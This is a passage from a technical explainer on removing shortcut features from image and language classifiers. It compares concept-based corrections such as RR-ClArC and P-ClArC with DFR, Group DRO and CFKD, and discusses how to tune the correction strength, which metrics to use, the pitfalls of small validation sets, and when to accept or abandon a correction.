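The correction also made the model less sensitive to gender, but much of the sensitivity remained. The share of answers that changed with the gender word fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension. It rose for two diseases, from 24.4% to 27.8% for hypertriglyceridemia and from 30.2% to 33.8% for venous insufficiency.

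Sakib and colleagues tested whether the method targeted errors related to gender. It fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word changed, but only 4.9% of those that persisted. To check whether the first kind were just easier to fix, they also pushed every error towards the right answer by the same amount. This fixed 13.7% of the errors that depended on gender and 14.8% of the others, so the gender-dependent errors were probably not easier to fix.

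The method also produced net gains with two other language models and on three other medical datasets. In one of those datasets, the model had been using mentions of alcohol and smoking to infer drug use, and the share of answers that depended on such mentions fell from 31.7% to 16.8%. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method works only when the possible answers are known in advance.

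## Choosing the correction strength and judging the result

For most of these corrections, the developer must choose a strength, such as the weight λ of the gradient penalty or the rate r of the single-weight edit. The model keeps using the shortcut if the strength is too low, and also loses core features if it is too high.

### Sweeping λ

Nobody can calculate the right λ in advance, so developers run a sweep. They repeat the correction with many values, starting from the same model each time, and compare the results on validation images. For RR-ClArC, Dreyer and colleagues tried 22 values from 50 to 10¹², each of them two or five times the one before. These values worked best on two of the tasks:

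| Network | Bone age | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| ResNet-18 | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹¹ |

The best values differ by a factor of 5,000. A value that suits one task may not suit another, even on the same network. For ResNet-18, the best value was 10¹¹ on the skin lesions, 200 times its best value on CelebA. For EfficientNet-B0, the best value was the second-highest in the sweep, so a slightly narrower search would have missed it.

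On VGG-16, biased accuracy rose with λ up to a turning point and then fell. The relevance on the artifact was lowest near the turning point. At higher values of λ, the heatmaps for hand X-rays and skin lesions no longer highlighted anything sensible. Small values of λ needed more epochs to take effect, while very large ones lowered accuracy further with each epoch.

A slightly wrong CAV is enough to produce such a curve. The table shows this for the toy bird classifier, which has weights of 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, with a CAV that tilts 20° towards the core feature. The correction uses the idealized penalty that keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The margin is the score in favour of the right answer, so a negative margin means a wrong answer.

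| λ | Weights (core, spurious) | Margin, usual background | Margin, unusual background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | (0.62, 0.96) | 1.58 | −0.34 |
| 4 | (0.39, 0.33) | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 10 | (0.31, 0.10) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 23 | (0.27, 0.00) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| very large | (0.24, −0.09) | 0.15 | 0.33 |

If the score is noisy, small margins turn into errors. The smaller of the two margins is largest at about λ = 23, so worst-group accuracy peaks there. Beyond that point, the background counts against the right answer on ordinary pictures. But even at the best λ, the core weight has fallen from 1 to 0.27, whereas with an exact CAV it would have stayed at 1.

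The λ with the highest biased accuracy isn't always the best. On the bone-age task, the ResNet-18 that Dreyer and colleagues selected was 74.2% accurate on brightened X-rays but 71.1% accurate on ordinary ones. A model that does better with the artifact than without it may have been corrected past the point where the artifact stops affecting its predictions, although sampling error could explain part of this gap.

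A more cautious rule is to choose the smallest λ whose biased accuracy is within one standard error of the best. With 1,260 validation images and an accuracy of 75%, one standard error is about 1.2 points. The sweep should also include λ = 0, because further training can change accuracy even without a penalty.

### What to measure before and after

No single measurement can detect both a remaining shortcut and a damaged core feature. A developer should therefore take several, on the same images before and after the correction:

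| Measurement | Purpose | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Detect damage to core features | Hardly changes if the damage affects only a few classes |
| Biased accuracy | Detect remaining reliance on the artifact | An artificial artifact may differ from real ones or cover part of the object |
| Worst-group accuracy | Find a failure that the average hides | Very uncertain if the group is small |
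| Size of the sensitivity | Measure the response to a small step along the CAV | Depends on the CAV, and ignores large steps and other directions |
| TCAV score | Find out whether the concept pushes the output in a consistent direction | Ignores the size of the push |
| Relevance on the artifact | Check which part of the image the answer came from | Needs an artifact with a definite location |
| Accuracy on related classes | Detect damage to classes that validly use the concept | Needs a list of those classes, which may have few images |

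The TCAV score can make a correction look weaker or stronger than it was. For ResNet-18 on skin lesions, RR-ClArC reduced the average size of the sensitivity by almost 99%, but the TCAV score fell only from 1.00 to 0.76 because most of the tiny sensitivities that remained were positive. For EfficientNet-B0 on CelebA, 74% of the sensitivity remained after the mask penalty, but the score moved from 0.25 to the ideal 0.50 because collars influenced the network's answers about equally often in each direction.

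The size of the sensitivity has a different weakness because it depends on the scale of the output. Halving all the weights of a linear head halves its sensitivity to every concept but changes none of its answers. Comparing sensitivity along the CAV with sensitivity along random directions shows whether the model has become less sensitive to the concept in particular. Sensitivity is also useless for judging P-ClArC if the developer measures it before the projection, where it is zero by construction.

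A model can still be biased even when the artifact receives little relevance. On VGG-16, the timestamp received 19.6% of the relevance before correction. The mask penalty reduced this to 6.8% and P-ClArC only to 15.9%, but biased accuracy was 49.6% with the mask penalty and 62.6% with P-ClArC. The mask penalty trains the network to respond less to those pixels, so low relevance there is weak evidence that the correction worked. A correction can also reduce relevance while severely damaging the model. On CelebA, P-ClArC cut the relevance of collars from 13.6% to 4.3% with VGG-16, but clean accuracy fell to 56.6%.

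A person needs to check the list of related classes, because the 20 that Dreyer and colleagues identified for the timestamp on VGG-16 also included "bathing cap" and "nematode", for which digits are not a valid feature. Accuracy on the related classes is still worth measuring, because P-ClArC lowered it on EfficientNet-B0 even though overall clean accuracy rose slightly, from 73.9% to 74.1%.

### A comparison with very little data

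Dreyer and colleagues had thousands of images and developed one of the methods they compared. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a test of RR-ClArC and P-ClArC with far less data, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small red square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
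| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Color cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 800 training and 200 validation images per version. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class had that class's usual value of the spurious feature. In the asymmetric version, only one class had this 98% split, and the other was split evenly. Every small group therefore had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles kept its 1,507 images and its natural correlation.

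They trained a ResNet-18 from random starting weights on each version. On symmetric Squares, the network was 97.5% accurate on the validation images but 51.1% on a balanced test set.

The study compared the two concept-level methods with three others:

- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset in which all groups are equally large.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, here while retraining the whole network. A strong penalty on large weights discourages the network from simply memorizing the few images in a small group.
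- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** uses an image generator to alter each image until the classifier changes its answer, and asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label, which often adds an example to a small group.

Each cell shows average group accuracy, which is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, and then worst-group accuracy. The first four corrections used the true group labels:

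| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
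| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
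| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Across the nine rows, average group accuracy rose by a mean of 4.2 points with DFR, 6.6 with Group DRO, 10.6 with P-ClArC, 14.3 with RR-ClArC and 19.4 with CFKD. RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC in eight rows, which agrees with Dreyer and colleagues' earlier results, though two of these leads were one point or less. P-ClArC never collapsed here, probably because Delzer and Bender retrained the head after inserting the projection.

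The results on CelebA Blond show that a correction can help one group while reducing accuracy for others. In the asymmetric version, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy by 2.4 points, or 9.6 points summed over the four groups. The group that was originally worst gained at least 25.5 points, so the other three together lost at least 15.9. Some of this loss is expected, because gender had helped the network in some of those groups. These figures don't show how much of the rest is overcorrection.

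### How far to trust the ranking

Bender was also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, the method with the best results. The comparison also gave CFKD an advantage, because its teacher, normally a human expert, was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data. CFKD therefore used information from images that the other methods never received. There is also no obvious remedy when CFKD fails. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it lowered worst-group accuracy, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

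DFR was at a disadvantage because it is meant to use images the network has not been trained on. None were available, so it reused 32 training images. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where it had 93 images per group, DFR came second. Training the network from random weights may also have hurt DFR, since Alavi's experiments suggest that retraining the last layer works much better on a network first trained on ImageNet.

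RR-ClArC might have done better on some datasets with a higher limit on λ. Delzer and Bender tried values between 0.1 and 10⁷, while the best values in the earlier experiments were all at least 10⁸. The two scales aren't directly comparable, however, because λ depends on the layer and the length of the CAV. Delzer and Bender also used only one starting network per dataset version, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

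The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. P-ClArC usually finished in one to two minutes, after at most 25 epochs. RR-ClArC sometimes took more than 200 epochs, and each epoch took 10% to 100% longer than in ordinary training. A developer has to repeat the training for every combination of λ, layer and type of CAV in the search. CFKD needed the most computation because it had to generate several altered versions of every image.

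### When the labels come from a search

Developers often have no group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups images with similar explanations. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, and the researchers had to outline most of the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional map.

This gave usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions, and none for gender. On CelebA Blond, the images often grouped by background color instead, and on Camelyon17, the most obvious group was a few images with a black bar. Background color and the black bar may both be real shortcuts that nobody had planted, but they weren't the ones being tested.

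The table shows average group accuracy with the true labels and then with the labels from SpRAy:

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
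| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Most results got worse, and on Follicles RR-ClArC ended up below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. The labels were poor on symmetric Smiling, where SpRAy put 30 images in one of the small groups and only 20% of them had the right label. But bad labels can't be the only cause, because on symmetric Squares the labels were almost perfect and RR-ClArC's accuracy still rose by 7 points. The likely cause is how the study chose among the corrected models.

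### Why two validation images are not enough

For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. In a group of two images, one error changes the group's accuracy by 50 points and the average of the four groups by 12.5 points. An error in a group of 98 images changes the average by only about a quarter of a point, so the choice of λ depends almost entirely on a few images.

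Suppose one value of λ gives a model that is 80% accurate on a small group and another gives a model that is 60% accurate. If their errors are independent and the validation set has only two images from that group, the better model scores higher 46% of the time, the worse one scores higher 15% of the time, and they tie 39% of the time. With 100 images, the better model would almost always score higher.

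A long sweep makes this worse. A model that is only 30% accurate on a small group has a 9% chance of getting both images right. Among 22 such models, the chance that at least one gets both right is 1 − 0.91²², or about 87%, again assuming independent errors. The real figure is lower because models trained with neighboring values of λ tend to make the same errors, but trying more settings still makes it more likely that the developer will choose a model that scored well by luck.

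In the study, P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond had the highest validation accuracy when the projection came after the first layer, but the highest test accuracy when it came after the sixth. On Follicles, the selected P-ClArC model used a filter-CAV and scored 76.6% on the test set, while a model with a pattern-CAV and otherwise identical settings scored 81.1%.

With the SpRAy labels on symmetric Smiling, RR-ClArC's selected model scored 57.0%. Another of the 20 models with the best validation scores would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels, so the CAV was good enough and the mislabelled validation images caused the failure. Selecting models by loss instead of accuracy made no substantial difference in preliminary tests.

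DFR and Group DRO have few settings to tune, so their results depend less on chance. Delzer and Bender suggest that this is why Group DRO's results were comparatively steady.

If a group's true accuracy is 80%, a developer needs about 64 images from that group to estimate it with a standard error of 5 points. When the bias comes from an artifact that can be added to images, the developer can turn every clean validation image into a biased one. Gender and the size of a follicle can't be added this way, so the developer has to collect more examples. If that is impossible, a method with few settings is probably safer than a long search over many settings.

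### Harm, useful gain and the starting prediction

A measurement can also make a weak correction look better than a good one. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for training methods meant to reduce the harm from an expert's corrections of concept scores.

Let Δℓ be the change in an image's loss when the expert corrects some of its concepts. Lai and colleagues average the increases and decreases separately:

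harm = average of max(0, Δℓ)
useful gain = average of max(0, −Δℓ)

The average loss after the correction is therefore

loss after = loss before + harm − useful gain

Harm can fall without any improvement in the corrected predictions. Here is a made-up example with two images:

| Model | Losses before | Losses after | Harm | Useful gain | Average loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
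| Weaker response | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Worse start | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The second model responds half as strongly, which halves the harm but leaves a higher loss. The third shows no harm, but only because its first prediction was already bad. Its corrected predictions are no better than the original model's.

Lai and colleagues tested this on breast ultrasound images from three sources. The models predicted whether a lesion was malignant, and experts had described each lesion in six fields, such as its margin and orientation. One training method minimized the average loss over the possible corrections, and the other minimized the worst loss. Lai and colleagues gave both models the same starting predictions to isolate the response to corrections, then tried all 62 ways of correcting some but not all of the fields.

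They trained models on all seven combinations of the three sources and tested each model on all three. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced harm but reduced useful gain by more, so the loss after correction was higher. For models trained only on a private collection of images, the difference in loss was 0.009 on that collection and 0.140 on one of the two public ones. A developer who compared the two training methods only by harm would have chosen the less helpful one on all three sources.

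Lai and colleagues also examined Verghese and colleagues' training penalty on harmful steps, using the same bird photographs. The penalty reduced harm for all 80 lists of concepts but also raised the loss for all 80. Almost all of the extra loss was there before any correction, as in the "worse start" example.

With the starting predictions held fixed, the penalty mainly weakened the response. Rescaling the responses of models with and without the penalty to the same level of harm was enough to bring their average harm, useful gain and loss to within 0.0005 of each other. This comparison covered corrections of one concept at a time.

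The same problem arises when removing a concept with a CAV, though these experiments didn't test that. A correction with λ = 0 spoils no correct answers, so a developer who counts only spoiled answers will always prefer the weakest correction. Counting repaired answers on the same images as well avoids this. The comparison should start from the original model, since a badly fine-tuned starting point would make any correction look better.

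### Accept, weaken, restrict or abandon

A developer can combine these measurements as follows:

1. Measure the gap between clean and biased accuracy in the uncorrected model. If it is no larger than the sampling error, leave the model alone.
2. Count the validation images in the smallest group. If there are only a few, add the artifact to clean images or collect more examples before running a sweep.
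3. Decide how much clean accuracy the correction may cost, both overall and in each class that validly uses the concept. Setting these limits in advance prevents the results from influencing them.
4. Sweep λ, including 0, and repeat the sweep with a random direction instead of the CAV. Choose the smallest λ that performs about as well as the best.
5. Measure the chosen model on test images that played no part in the choice, and check its accuracy on any other known shortcut.

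The test results then suggest one of four decisions:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Biased accuracy rises and every loss is within its limit | Accept |
| Biased accuracy rises but clean accuracy falls too far, and a smaller λ keeps most of the gain | Weaken |
| The loss falls mainly on certain classes or on inputs without the artifact | Restrict |
| No λ meets the limits, or a random direction works as well as the CAV | Abandon |

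RR-ClArC on the VGG-16 bone-age task is a clear case for accepting. Biased accuracy rose by 28 points and clean accuracy didn't change.

A smaller λ is worth trying for EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions, since clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points. The threshold calculated earlier, with about 30% of images containing the artifact, holds only if all errors are equally serious. But the artifact had made the network favor melanoma, so the errors the correction removed were probably mostly false alarms, while the new errors on clean images could include missed cancers. If an error on a clean image counts three times as much, the threshold rises to about 57%.

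A developer can restrict a correction in two ways. If it damages other classes, as the timestamp correction did with digital clocks, the developer can penalize only the score of the class that relies on the artifact. If it damages clean inputs, a reactive correction can leave them unchanged, provided that its detector works on real artifacts. Either restriction can also prevent the correction from working, so the restricted correction needs the same tests again.

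Before abandoning a correction, a developer should check whether the CAV is the problem. Recomputing it from paired images, from a single class or at another layer may fix it. If it doesn't, the developer can retrain the last layer on balanced data that the network has not seen, to test whether the frozen layers contain enough of the core features. If accuracy stays low, no change to the last layer is likely to help, and the developer must either retrain more of the network on better data or avoid using the model where the shortcut could cause errors.
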